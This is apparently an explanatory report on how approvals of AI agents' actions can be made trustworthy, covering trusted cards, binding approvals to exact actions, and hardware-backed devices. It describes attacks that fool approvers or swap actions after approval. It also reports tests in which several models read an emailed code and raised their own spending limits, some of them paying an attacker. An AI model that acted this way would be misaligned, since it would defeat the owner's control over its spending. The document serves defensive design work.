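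A wallet can't translate most transactions on its own because every service on Ethereum arranges its data differently. Under the standard, a service's developers publish a file that gives each field a label and a format. In an example from Trail of Bits, a raw amount of 500000000000000000 becomes 0.5 ETH, and the screen shows a swap for at least 800 USDC (a digital dollar) with an expiry date. Before the standard, a service needed its own app for each brand of wallet. Fewer than 200 such apps existed for Ledger devices in June 2025, and many were just simple wallets.

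According to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits*, anyone can submit a description file, independent reviewers attest to its accuracy, and each wallet decides which sources to trust. A dishonest service could still submit a misleading file, but the risk is smaller than with a summary written by an agent. The file is written once and reviewers can examine it beforehand, whereas an agent writes its summary for one person at the moment of the request.

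Clear signing might have given Bybit's signers a warning they could understand. It would have helped only if they had read the device's screen.

### Weng's four conditions

An AI agent poses a harder version of the wallet problem. Weng defines Consent Integrity by four conditions, which have to hold for every consequential action:

1. A trusted component computes what the person sees from the action itself, and takes nothing from the agent's account of it.
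2. The result includes the facts that matter for security, even if the action is written in a disguised form. These are network destinations, running code from the network, reading passwords or keys, irreversible destruction, gaining extra privileges and writing outside the project folder.
3. The agent can neither draw on the channel that carries the request nor answer through it.
4. No other action runs under that consent.

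No program can fully meet the second condition. A payment can be described by its amount and payee, but a coding agent may run a command that starts another program, and the command's text may reveal little about what that program does. If a checker always answers yes or no when asked whether a program will delete files, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. A checker can avoid such errors only if it is allowed to return "unknown" for some programs.

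In everyday cases, a program may come only in compiled form, which is hard to analyze, or a script may fetch its instructions from the network after the person has approved it.

Weng therefore settles for a guarantee relative to the analyzer, the part that decodes actions. The analyzer must report every dangerous fact it can establish and mark as uninspectable or high-risk anything it can't classify. The aim is to have no "silent approval bypasses", in which a dangerous action runs without either kind of warning. This is a fail-safe default applied to descriptions, so the person will sometimes have to decide about an action the analyzer couldn't classify.

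### One trust list, two kinds of error

Weng built a prototype of about 500 lines. It undoes common encodings, opens the scripts that a command refers to and tracks where files came from. If it finds no danger and recognizes the tool as trusted, it lets the command run without a prompt. Weng measured it on two public catalogues by other people, one of ways to abuse ordinary command-line tools and one of examples of normal use:

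| | Catalogued abuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Number of commands | 1,330 | 28,798 |
| Prompt naming a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90.0% of the abuses, but two-thirds of those warnings amounted to "cannot tell". Ordinary commands were even more likely than abuses to trigger a prompt, so users could learn almost nothing about danger from a prompt unless it named one.

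Both weaknesses come from the list of trusted tools. Every abuse that passed silently went through a tool on the list, and most of the ordinary commands that the prototype marked uninspectable got that mark only because their tool was not on it. Adding tools would reduce the pointless prompts but let more abuses through, and removing tools would do the reverse. After Weng extended the prototype to detect more kinds of dangerous reading and writing, the share of abuses that passed silently fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. This kind of analysis can improve the trade-off but can't remove it.

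The figures may overstate both the danger of the silent passes and the number of prompts. Of the 133 silent passes, 85 wrote to temporary folders and 8 were harmless basics such as creating a folder. Another 19 wrote files inside the project, which the prototype is supposed to catch when something later uses them. In the other 21, a trusted tool had a dangerous feature that the analyzer missed. The catalogue of ordinary commands covers 6,503 tools, with an average of four or five examples each. Programmers mostly use a few familiar tools, so with a well-chosen list the prompt rate would probably be far below 87.0% in practice.

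Weng also wrote 22 deceptive test cases, and the prototype explained or flagged all of them. Weng puts more weight on the outside catalogue because an earlier version scored perfectly on its own test cases while missing common abuses.

None of these figures comes from a test of a complete gate. Weng specified the trusted path but assumed it existed rather than building it, and the tests used a stand-in for the agent. Even a perfectly accurate analysis would not stop an agent from imitating a prompt in its own terminal, and Weng considers a separate channel the strongest option.

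### What the approver reads

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much a trusted card helps when the agent lies. They replayed tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, in 609 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. In each one the agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to do what the user had asked. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Simulated approver | Agent's description only | Trusted card with the agent's text | Trusted card alone |
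|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the card against the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's text | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The remaining 0.03 came entirely from actions that the policy allowed without human approval, such as fetching a web page. No card appears for these actions, so the fix would be a stricter rule about what needs approval.

A common design prints the agent's explanation under an accurate card, with a label that says not to trust it. The second row shows that the card then makes no difference to an approver who goes by the explanation. Kodathala and colleagues keep the explanation folded away by default, but leaving it out altogether worked even better for this approver. However, without it the approver may have no indication of why the agent proposed an action.

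The simulated approver that checks the card compares all of it with the card the task should have produced. No person does this, and Kodathala and colleagues treat its result as an upper bound. Another simulated approver believes what the agent says and checks nothing else. Real people presumably fall between the two, but tests with language models as approvers don't show where.

Leaving details off the card also lets more attacks through. With honest descriptions and an approver that overlooks some differences, 20% of attacks got past a card showing only payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card. The shorter card didn't show an extra email recipient or a changed message body. The miss rates were assumed, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

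### A card outside the web page

Irshad and colleagues built a trusted card for a working browser agent. Just before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the form's real destination, recipient and amount. The browser shows these details on the card in its own window frame, where the web page can't draw, and makes "Deny" the default. The card shows an "elevated" risk mark if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or only wanted information. When the form goes out, the software checks the recipient and the amount again.

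The researchers tested this on 24 local web pages, 13 of them malicious. On one, a button labelled "Save draft" sent a money transfer. Without any approval step, 78% of attacks succeeded across five models. A conventional prompt that repeated the page's label reduced this only to 72%. With the card, no attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 80% without an approval step.

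The 0% result came from a simulated person, a rule that refused every card marked "elevated" and approved the rest. A program that blocked those actions outright would also have scored 0%, with no person involved. The experiment shows that the risk rule and the final check caught every attack in this collection, but it doesn't show that people would read the card and refuse. The conventional prompt was also tested with a simulated user, which was easy to fool because it objected only to a few alarming words.

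The finding that the card never blocked a legitimate task has a similar limitation. The researchers designed the legitimate pages to pass a correct gate, with forms that either stayed on the same site or used details the user had supplied. A request such as "write to the address on this page" would probably trigger the "elevated" mark, because the user hasn't named the recipient. A real user could still approve it, but the simulated user would always refuse.

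The samples are also small and uneven. Two of the five models account for 248 of the 293 trials, and one of the other three had only seven. The paper calls all five open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, but Gemini-2.5-Flash is a proprietary Google model. The agreement across models is still believable because the card doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

The browser card's task is simpler than that of Weng's analyzer because a web form has named fields, so trusted code can read the recipient and the amount directly. The email in the earlier example also has named fields. Designers can take advantage of such fields by giving agents narrow tools. If an agent sends mail through a tool with fixed fields, the card can list every recipient, but if it sends the same mail through a compiled program, the most accurate description the card can give may be "uninspectable".

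## Binding one approval to one action

An accurate card protects the owner only if the action it shows is the one that runs. Some time always passes between the tap on "approve" and the execution, whether a second or a weekend, and until then the request is just data in a program. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) calls this delay the approval-to-execution gap.

Approvals that aren't bound to one action usually cover more than the owner meant. If the owner approves a session, every call in that session can run. If the owner approves the email tool so that a report can go to the boss, the next email may go to anyone. A six-digit code works only once, but it carries no information about what it is for, so the code someone types in for a $40 payment would also release a $4,000 payment.

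### The European payment rule

Banks had this problem before AI agents did. EU law requires strong customer authentication, typically a password plus a phone, when someone starts an electronic payment. Remote payments also require *dynamic linking*, which the European Banking Authority (EBA) explains as authentication that links the transaction to a specific amount and payee.

The details are in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* of a 2018 regulation. The payer must know the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either one voids it. The code the bank accepts must correspond to the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to.

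The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. Its introduction, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), allows one-time passwords and digital signatures alike, so even a short code can comply if the payment goes into its calculation. Suppose the bank and the owner's phone share a secret key *k*, and the phone computes

code = f(*k*, amount, payee).

The phone produces a code for a €40 payment to a shoe shop. If something changes the amount to €400 in transit, the bank computes f for €400, gets a different code and refuses the payment. With six digits, the two codes have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, which is tolerable if the bank allows only a few attempts.

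When a company approves a batch of payments at once, the code has to be specific to the total and the payees. Someone who submitted a question to the EBA pointed out that a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. Getting a person to check them is much harder than binding the code to them, since a digest covers a thousand account numbers as easily as one.

The amount and payee almost fully define a payment, but they don't cover an email's subject, body or attachments, and they don't apply to deleting a folder. A gate for AI agents therefore has to bind each approval to every argument of the call.

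### How Agent Step-Up binds a call

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that does this. It is called Agent Step-Up (ASU), and it produced the trusted card for the email with the hidden recipient. An approval goes through six steps:

1. The agent sends a tool call. The gateway rewrites it in a standard form called the *descriptor*, which contains the tool, every argument, and the user, session and agent involved.
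2. The gateway computes *h*, the SHA-256 digest of the descriptor. If its policy requires approval, it stores the descriptor and gives the agent nothing but an approval identifier.
3. The owner opens the gateway's approval page on a phone and sees the card.
4. If the owner approves, the phone's passkey signs a *challenge*, *c*.
5. The gateway checks the signature against the owner's public key. It also checks that the signature came through the right web address, and that the owner used a PIN or biometric.
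6. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway changes the approval from "approved" to "used" and runs the descriptor it stored in step 2.

The challenge is itself a digest:

*c* = SHA-256(label, *h*, approval identifier, nonce, grant digest).

The label marks the signature as an approval, so a signature the same passkey made for another purpose can't be used as one. The *nonce*, a number used once, makes two approvals of identical payments different. The last field is empty unless the owner ticks "allow similar". The gateway writes the five items as named fields instead of running them together, because "12" followed by "3" would otherwise look the same as "1" followed by "23".

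The system checks that the approval is unused and marks it "used" in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two requests arriving at the same instant could both pass the check, and the payment would go out twice.

### A payment with two digits swapped

Suppose the owner approves a payment of $250 to account 4417. Leaving out the session details, the descriptor is roughly

`{"amount":"250.00","currency":"USD","payee":"4417","tool":"pay"}`

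The agent then returns with the identifier and a fresh copy of the arguments, in which the payee is 4471. An attacker may have changed the number, or the model may have copied it incorrectly. The gateway puts the new arguments in standard form and computes their digest, *h*′. Because the digits are swapped, *h*′ differs from *h*, so the gateway returns an error and pays nobody.

The agent could also return with only the identifier. The gateway then pays account 4417, because the payment to that account is the only one stored under that identifier. This second safeguard is arguably simpler, because the agent never supplies the arguments of the call that runs.

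The standard form must be unambiguous, because if two programs read the same text differently, an approval for one action could authorize another. ASU rejects any argument a tool hasn't declared and allows only one amount per call, so programs can't disagree about which amount applies. It stores shell commands as lists of separate arguments instead of one string.

### When the target changes and the text doesn't

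An argument can stay the same while its meaning changes. For example, if a file path runs through a link and someone points the link elsewhere after the approval, the path still produces the same digest. ASU resolves links before it computes the digest, but only when the action runs on the gateway's own computer.

The same thing happens when no files are involved. An owner approves the cancellation of an order that hasn't shipped, but the order ships before the agent acts. Every argument still matches what the owner approved, but the result may now be a return fee instead of a refund.

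*Beyond Approved Actions* addresses this with EffectMatch, a system that binds the approval to the expected result and to the state of the records at the time. If the target, value or state changes, the approval becomes void. Each approval grants a single execution right, and presenting the approval again returns that same right instead of creating another. However, somebody has to work out the expected result of each action beforehand. In the tests of independent approval, the researchers wrote the task specifications by hand, and doing the same for a general-purpose agent would be a lot of work.

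State binding also causes refusals even when there is no attack. If a shared record changes every few minutes, an approval may be void by the time the agent uses it. This seems worth the annoyance for a cancellation or a large transfer, but probably not for posting a comment.

### Approving similar actions in advance

Owners don't want to approve every status email, so ASU lets them approve similar actions in advance with a grant. If the owner ticks "allow similar", the gateway, not the agent, writes the grant's terms, and the passkey signs their digest as part of the challenge. A grant can let the amount vary up to a cap and the text vary up to a set length, but the recipient, account, file path and web address always stay fixed. Each grant covers one tool in one session, has a limited number of uses and expires at a set time.

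This still binds the approval, but to a narrow set of actions instead of one. It also makes a careless tap more harmful. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who approves without reading 30% of the time, and tested an agent that tried to reuse a grant for a new recipient. The attack succeeded in 30% of trials where the design had no grants and in 70% with ASU, because a careless approval of a grant also approved its later uses. With a more attentive simulated approver, grants reduced the rate from 20% to zero. These percentages depend on assumed error rates, but a grant plausibly makes the owner's attention, or lack of it, matter more.

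### What the proofs establish

Kodathala and colleagues also modeled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that either proves a protocol has a stated property or finds an attack. In the model, the attacker controls the agent, chooses every call, sees everything the gateway returns and can send the gateway any message. Tamarin checked 53 properties, and every verdict matched what the researchers expected.

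That doesn't mean 53 proofs of safety, since many of the expected verdicts were failures. The researchers deliberately weakened the design to see which property would break:

| Weakened design | Result in Tamarin |
|---|---|
| The approval covers a session, not an action | The action that runs can differ from the approved one |
| The agent writes the card | The signature matches the action that ran, but the person may have approved something else |
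| A one-time code passes through the agent's chat | The code works only once, but for any action |
| The gateway never marks approvals as used | Only single use fails |
| The passkey gives way to a secret key that both sides hold | Only proof to outsiders fails, since either side could have made the approval |

The failures make the successes more convincing. A model in which nothing ever goes wrong may simply be too crude to contain an attack.

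The main results depend on three assumptions: the person decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, only the owner can register the owner's first passkey (closed enrollment), and the approval page accurately shows the action being approved. Without closed enrollment, the agent could register its own key and approve its own calls, so ASU requires a one-time token that reaches the owner by another route. The passkey displays nothing, so a page that showed a different action could mislead the owner, as the altered page misled Bybit's signers.

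The single-use property requires none of the three assumptions. The result that the owner's device signed the digest of the executed action requires only the closed enrollment assumption. The strongest result, that the person approved that action beforehand, requires all three, including the first, which is about human behavior.

The model also leaves out the nonce and the expiry time. An approval identifier that is new for every request replaces both in the model, so the omission doesn't weaken the single-use proof. But the proofs are no evidence that the nonce itself works. They also don't cover the free text that a grant leaves open, or the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python, where an ordinary bug could break a property that holds in the model.

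### What the tests add

The researchers then ran the gateway through 27,108 scripted trials with a fully compromised agent. They counted an attack as successful if a mock ledger recorded the action, regardless of what the agent reported. Four attacks succeeded every time against an approval that covered a session: replacing the arguments after approval, reusing an approval, extending it to a new recipient and redirecting a link. None of them succeeded against ASU with the more attentive approver. Replacing the arguments and redirecting a link also succeeded every time against a one-time code.

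The results of 100% and 0% follow almost directly from the designs, and Kodathala and colleagues call them expected. If nothing compares the approved action with the one about to run, a swap works on every attempt, so more trials would add nothing. The trials do show that the program behaves as the protocol prescribes. Each scenario used a single scripted technique, so an attacker who tried many might still find a flaw.

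The session approval passes the single-use test in Tamarin, but it could be used twice in the trials. The proof counts executions per approval identifier, and one session approval can probably cover several identifiers.

Binding also adds little processing time. On a laptop, the gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to put a call on hold and about the same to check a passkey approval, not counting the network or the time the owner spends reading. That is too short to be a good reason why four frameworks in the October 2026 audit failed on binding.

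### Who signs what in other designs

ASU is a research prototype, and Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that its ingredients are older. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* uses signed mandates for purchases. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specify CIBA, a way to approve a request on a separate device. Microsoft publishes an open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which includes an approval protocol known as ADR 0030. Two proposals submitted to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, define signed receipts: Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, and Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*. They differ mainly in who signs and who can check the result:

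| Design | Signer | Signed content | Who can check it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASU | The owner's passkey | The whole call, for one use | Anyone with the owner's public key | Research prototype |
| AP2 | The user, or the agent within limits the user signed | The shop's exact checkout | Shop, card provider, network, payment processor | Version 0.2, in development |
| CIBA | The identity provider | Tokens for the requesting application | Services that trust the provider | Final since September 2021 |
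| ADR 0030 | No approver signature | Nothing (the gate stores a digest of the action) | Whoever runs the gate | Accepted by the project in June 2026 |
| Schrock's receipts | The approver's key | The action, policy, recipient and expiry | Anyone with trusted copies of the keys and log | Draft |
| Farley's receipts | The system that made the decision | The decision | Anyone with that system's public key | Draft |

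### Payment mandates

In AP2, the shop first signs a checkout containing the cart and the price. The digest of that checkout goes into two mandates. The Checkout Mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy these items, and the Payment Mandate is for the companies that move the money. When the user is present, they see the final checkout on the Trusted Surface and sign both mandates. The shop then verifies that the digest matches the checkout it created, so the purchase fails if the price has changed since the approval.

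The payment companies see the digest of the checkout. Anyone who sees the digest could discover what is in the cart by computing the digests of likely carts and looking for a match. AP2 therefore requires the shop to use a type of signature that is different each time, which prevents this guessing.

If the user is absent, the binding is looser. The user signs an *open* mandate that contains limits and the agent's public key. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and the verifiers check that the purchase falls within the limits. AP2 recommends the shortest workable expiry. It also forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until the agent has received a rejection of the previous attempt, so that one mandate can't pay for several purchases.

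AP2 places this duty on the shopping agent, which it also treats as a potential attacker, and a compromised agent would ignore the rule. Tests by Kodathala and colleagues found a related weakness in AP2's reference software. The software applies a budget to the sum of several payments only if the developer stores the running total. Otherwise, two payments that are each under budget both pass, even if together they exceed it. The verifier can fix both problems by keeping its own record of what a mandate has already paid for. In the same tests, AP2 rejected every attempt to change the amount or payee of a signed mandate.

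A record should also show whether a person approved the purchase itself or only the limits. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes one mark to show that the agent is acting within its mandate and a separate mark to show that a human approved the specific action. The second mark comes with the approver's own passkey signature.

Kodathala and colleagues tested version 0.2 of AP2, and the protocol may still change. In April 2026, PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported that Google had donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, where a working group will review and develop it further.

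### CIBA and its binding message

CIBA is the oldest and most settled of these designs. An application asks an identity provider, such as a bank's login service, for the user's approval. The provider contacts the user's phone, and if the user agrees, it issues tokens to the application. A typical use is confirming a shop terminal payment on the phone. Some companies now use CIBA for agents, with an extension that adds the action's details to the request. Kodathala and colleagues note that even then, the requesting application supplies those details and the user signs nothing. The token is a *bearer* token, which works for whoever holds it.

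The specification's optional `binding_message` field holds a short text, such as a random code, that appears on both devices so that the user can see they belong to the same transaction. Despite the field's name, the text is not computed from the action. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*, a draft profile of CIBA for banks, acknowledges that when a genuine and a fraudulent request arrive together, comparing the two messages may be the user's only way to tell them apart. The draft suggests passing the message to the phone as a QR code instead. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, requires the field but fills it with a statement of purpose, which informs the user but does not bind the approval to the action.

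Comparing the two screens is an even weaker check with an agent, because the agent may control one of them. CIBA specifies where the user approves, but a gate built on it needs a digest of the action from somewhere else.

### Microsoft's action-bound approval

ADR 0030 includes that digest. Each approval covers the whole action, works only once and follows the fail-safe default. ADR 0030 doesn't accept a language model's output as a human approval. Kodathala and colleagues rated it the strongest outside design they tested. In their tests, an action that someone changed after approval did not run.

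They did find an inconsistency in how it writes decimal numbers. For three of five sample numbers, a checker written in another programming language would compute a different digest. This fault is on the safe side because a mismatch blocks a legitimate action rather than releasing a false one, but finding out why a correct payment keeps failing could be frustrating. Following the common standard for writing numbers would fix it.

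The larger difference from ASU is that the approver doesn't sign. The company running the gate can verify that an approval matched an action, but an outsider has to trust the company. That may be adequate for an internal tool.

### Signed receipts

Schrock wants approvals that outsiders can check. The approver signs the digest of the action together with the policy version, a nonce, an expiry time and the service meant to carry it out. If several people must approve, all their signatures also contain the same random value for that attempt, so nobody can combine approvals from different attempts to reach a quorum.

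A signature alone can't prevent an approval from being used twice. The June version of IETF's draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) stated that anyone could confirm offline that a human had approved an action "exactly once", but the August version withdraws this claim. A receipt is a fixed string of data that doesn't change when someone uses a copy elsewhere, so two servers that each receive a copy and can't contact each other will both find it valid and unused. Preventing a second use requires a shared online record, such as the one ASU's gateway keeps.

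Farley's receipts instead record what the system that applied the policy decided, for example that it held an action for human approval. That system signs the receipt, and the approver's key isn't involved. Farley acknowledges that the signature proves only what the signer asserted, so a receipt from a compromised system could record an approval that nobody gave.

Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months at most. Schrock's expires on February 10, 2027, and Farley's on March 2. The "Standards Track" label on Schrock's draft shows its intended status, not an endorsement. Other proposals overlap with these drafts, including Toraman's *The NOA Action Digest*, which proposes a shared digest for human-approved actions. It is too early to build a system that depends on any one of these formats lasting.

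### What a valid signature can't show

A signature over the exact action proves that a particular key signed it. Linking the key to a person requires another record, such as a company directory, and Schrock's draft leaves the accuracy of that directory to whoever maintains it. The draft also has an optional check that ties the signature to the text the signing program was meant to display. Schrock writes that passing this check doesn't prove that the text reached the screen or that the person understood it.

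AP2 makes a stronger claim, describing its verified mandates as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. That is reasonable if the Trusted Surface worked properly, but the mandate can't prove that it did. According to Kodathala and colleagues, ASU's receipts prove what the device signed even if the approval page showed false information, but they prove what the person approved only if the page was accurate and the person relied on the card.

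The difference could matter a great deal in a dispute. Someone who clicked "OK" in a chat can plausibly argue that the click was for something else. They would have a much harder case if their passkey had signed a $250 payment to account 4471, even if the screen showed 4417. AP2 leaves dispute resolution outside its scope, so it doesn't settle who bears the loss when the signature is valid but the display was wrong.

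## Separate devices and attestation

A valid signature shows that someone or something used a key, so it protects the owner only if the agent can't use that key too. The same is true of a one-time code or a tap on a screen. Asking for approval on a separate device may help, but several of the devices people already use for this still leave room for a false approval.

### Ten models and a one-cent limit

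Circle's agent wallet emails the owner a one-time code before it changes the agent's spending limit. Breckenridge and colleagues tested how often an agent that can read the owner's mail would enter the code itself. They limited the wallet to one cent a day and gave the agent access to the wallet, the web and the mailbox that received the codes. The agent's standing instructions were to act only on the owner's requests, to treat emails as information, not orders, and to ask when a request conflicted with the owner's constraints. No task mentioned the limit.

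Ten models attempted each of three tasks 20 times, which makes 600 runs:

| Task | Attacker | Models that raised the limit at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Pay three invoices of one cent each | None | 9 of 10 |
| Pay the same invoices | Sends an email encouraging the agent to raise the limit | 7 of 10 |
| Summarize the mailbox | Sends emails that pose as the owner and ask for a payment | 5 of 10, all of which also paid the attacker |

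Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never raised its limit when there was no attacker. It paid what the limit allowed and told the owner about the remaining invoices. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that raises its limit in one run out of ten would still have a 12% chance of never doing so in 20 runs.

More capable models weren't consistently better, and the same model often behaved differently between runs. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the limit less often when the attacker's email was present. They recognized the email as likely manipulation and left the decision to the owner, but without it they sometimes raised the limit on their own. The attacker who posed as the owner succeeded mostly against Qwen and DeepSeek models.

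The payments were tiny, and the invoice task described the agent as running without supervision, which may have made it less likely to wait for an answer. The rates could differ for a $5,000 invoice. But an owner who sets a limit expects it to hold regardless of how the agent assesses the amount.

The approval step failed because the agent could enter the emailed code itself. Circle's setup guide had earlier noted, in neutral terms, that an agent with access to the inbox could log in for the owner and perform every wallet operation. It also told users that the agent could operate the wallet only if it had access to their login email, which reads almost like advice to connect the mailbox. Breckenridge and colleagues reported their results to Circle on September 22, 2026. The guide now warns: "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account." Owners should enter the code themselves.

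Circle still confirms each change to a spending policy with an emailed code, so the limit holds only if the owner keeps the agent from reading that email.

### Why a better protocol isn't enough

Breckenridge and colleagues proved that no exchange of messages can fix this without a separate device if every message between the person and the service passes through a machine the agent controls.

A protocol specifies how the person's side replies to each request, depending on whether the person approves. The agent can run its own copy of the person's side, pass it the service's requests and tell it that the person approved. The service then receives the same messages it would receive if a person had approved, so if it accepts real approvals, it must also accept the agent's forgery.

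In symbols, let *H* be the person, *P* the machine, *S* the service and *m* an action. Let *V* be everything *S* receives, from enrollment onwards, when *H* approves *m*. A protocol is *complete* if *S* accepts honest approvals:

Accept(*V*, *m*) = 1.

It is *approval-binding* if *S* accepts *m* only when *H* has seen and approved it:

Accept(*V*, *m*) = 1 only if Approved(*m*) = 1.

When *P* runs its copy of *H*, the service receives the same *V* and accepts *m*, but Approved(*m*) = 0. Therefore, if *H* and *S* can communicate only through *P*, no complete protocol is approval-binding (Theorem 4).

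The proof assumes that the person and the service start without a shared secret. A password that the owner chooses on the same machine doesn't provide one, because the agent can read it before it reaches the service. The table of random numbers that Stabell-Kulø and colleagues used in 1999 would provide one, but only if it reached the owner by another route, such as in person. Breckenridge and colleagues count a bank branch as a possible trusted party, so handing over the table at a branch would supply the trusted party that the theorem requires.

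The proof also assumes that the agent can imitate whatever the protocol asks of the person. A test that only humans could pass would break this assumption. Websites have long used such tests to keep out automated visitors, but Breckenridge and colleagues note that traditional bot detection is becoming less effective against agents.

Theorem 4 describes the worst case, in which the agent controls the whole machine. Sandboxes and permissions often prevent an agent from gaining that control. The theorem rules out a guarantee against forgery, but it doesn't show how often a particular agent will forge an approval.

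### What a trusted device has to provide

Suppose the owner also has a trusted device *T*, which the agent does not control. *T* helps only if it has sound links to both the person and the service.

The device can be linked to the person in two ways. It can show the person something the agent can't read, such as a random code next to the action. The person then types the action and the code into the computer, and the device signs the action only if the code matches. Alternatively, the device can take input from the person that the agent can't forge, such as the press of a physical button.

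The same choice exists on the service's side. The device can send the service something the agent can't forge, or the service can send the device a secret the agent can't read. Theorem 7 states that a complete, approval-binding protocol exists if and only if

[secret(*T*→*H*) or unforgeable(*H*→*T*)] and [secret(*S*→*T*) or unforgeable(*T*→*S*)].

Here "secret" means that the agent can't read messages in that direction, and "unforgeable" means that it can't alter them or insert its own.

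An approval device needs a secure link to both the person and the service. Otherwise, the agent can impersonate the person to the device or the device to the service. For example, even if an owner has a good approval device with a screen and a button, the agent can register its own key instead if the service can't recognize the device at enrollment.

A button alone isn't enough, because a press conveys only "yes". If the agent controls the screen on which the owner reads the request, the owner may press the button for one action while the device signs another. To prevent this, the device can show the action on a screen the agent can't alter. A keypad on which the owner enters the whole action would also work, though few people would want to use one.

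In this model the agent can still block or delay any message, including a legitimate approval, but the service doesn't act until an approval arrives. The proof assumes that signatures can't be forged and random values can't be guessed, so it doesn't give the probability of guessing a short code. It also assumes that the service already has a record of which person holds the device. In practice, a company might enroll the device before the agent gets access to the computer.

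### Attestation and keys that stay put

Key attestation lets a service recognize a genuine device from a distance. When Android first offered hardware storage for keys, an app or remote server had no reliable way to verify that a key was really in it, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*. Android 7.0 added attestation to solve this. A typical enrollment has four steps:

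1. The service sends the device a random challenge.
2. The device creates a key pair in its secure hardware and keeps the private key there.
3. The hardware issues a certificate that contains the public key and the challenge. On Android, the certificate also lists limits on the key's use and the state of the phone when it created the key.
4. The service follows a chain of signatures from this certificate up to the manufacturer's root key, which it already trusts.

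For Android phones, the certificate chain has to end in Google's attestation root, according to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*. The service should also check the security level in the certificate, because Android can attest to keys held only in software.

Attestation describes a key but does not show that anyone approved anything. Android can produce the certificate for a fingerprint-protected key without asking for a fingerprint. The service therefore needs a separate signature for each approval.

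It also matters whether the owner can copy the private key. Some devices allow this so that losing the device doesn't mean losing money. An honest owner won't give the copy to the agent, but an owner who is tired of approving things might. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore distinguish *weak* protection, which holds against the agent as long as the person is honest, from *strong* protection, which also holds when the person tries to hand approval over to the agent.

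| The device's key | Sound link to the service if the person is honest | Sound link if the person wants to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| No attestation | No | No |
| Attestation, but the owner can copy the key | Yes | No |
| Attestation, and nobody can copy the key | Yes | Yes |

Weak protection may be enough for an owner protecting their own money. Strong protection matters to an employer or regulator that requires a human decision. With weak protection, an employee who approved a bad transfer could claim that the agent had the key, and the company couldn't disprove it. Strong protection rules out that excuse, but the employee may still have approved the transfer without reading it. The employee could also lend the device to a colleague, unless every approval needs a biometric check. Breckenridge and colleagues also leave out the case of an owner who builds a machine to press the button.

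*Agent Authenticator*, the November 2026 design that separates an agent's own signature from a human's approval, makes attestation easier for services to use by translating manufacturers' different attestation formats into four levels. Level 0 covers keys in ordinary software, and level 1 covers key stores without hardware isolation. At level 2, dedicated hardware holds the key. At level 3, the hardware also isolates the agent's code and checks which software is running. A service could, for example, require level 2 and a human approval before anyone publishes a software package.

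These levels grade the agent's key. For the human approver, the design only recommends a passkey tied to one device. It should probably require one wherever the service needs strong protection, because some passkeys sync between their owner's devices. The design has no full implementation yet, so nobody has tested how well the levels work across manufacturers.

### Which devices qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues applied the two conditions of Theorem 7 to devices and apps in use today. "None" in this table means no guarantee against an agent that controls the owner's computer:

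| Device or method | Sound link to the person | Sound link to the service | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text message | No | No | None |
| Authenticator app that shows six-digit codes | No | No | None |
| FIDO2 security key without a screen | No | Yes | None |
| Phone app with approve and deny buttons (Duo Mobile) | Yes, if well configured | No | None |
| Ledger hardware wallet, key from the recovery phrase | Yes | Only if the owner is honest | Weak |
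| Ledger hardware wallet, key that never leaves it | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Wultra Talisman, a security key with a screen | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Countersign, a prototype phone app | Yes | Yes | Strong |

An authenticator app computes its codes from a secret it shares with the service. At enrollment, that secret usually appears on the computer's screen as a QR code, so an agent that controls the computer can copy it. The app also doesn't show the action being approved, and its code isn't tied to a specific action.

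A FIDO2 security key, such as a YubiKey, is a small device that plugs into the computer and signs when its owner touches it. Software can't fake the touch or extract the key, and the manufacturer can attest to both. But the device has no screen, so, like the smart card of 1999, it lacks trusted rendering, a reliable way to show the owner what they are signing. The Wultra Talisman adds a screen. The service puts the action into the data to be signed, the Talisman displays it, and the owner confirms by entering a PIN on the Talisman's own keypad.

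Duo's app has the opposite problem. The phone can show the action and ask for a fingerprint, but Duo sends the service that requested the approval only "allow" or "deny", with no evidence that the key belongs to the genuine app. Breckenridge and colleagues think that on Android this could be strong protection for a service that trusts Duo to check everything properly, but the service can't verify those checks. The app's code isn't public, so they also had to assume that it signs what it displays.

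The two Ledger rows describe the same hardware. Owners of Ledger devices normally keep a recovery phrase, and could use it to rebuild their keys on another device or in software that the agent controls. The devices also contain a manufacturer-signed key that never leaves the secure chip, and an approval app built around that key would give strong protection. Ledger currently ships no such app, so the strong rating describes what the hardware could support.

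A strong rating doesn't mean the owner will understand the screen, as the Bybit theft showed. Breckenridge and colleagues leave the wording of requests to the service.

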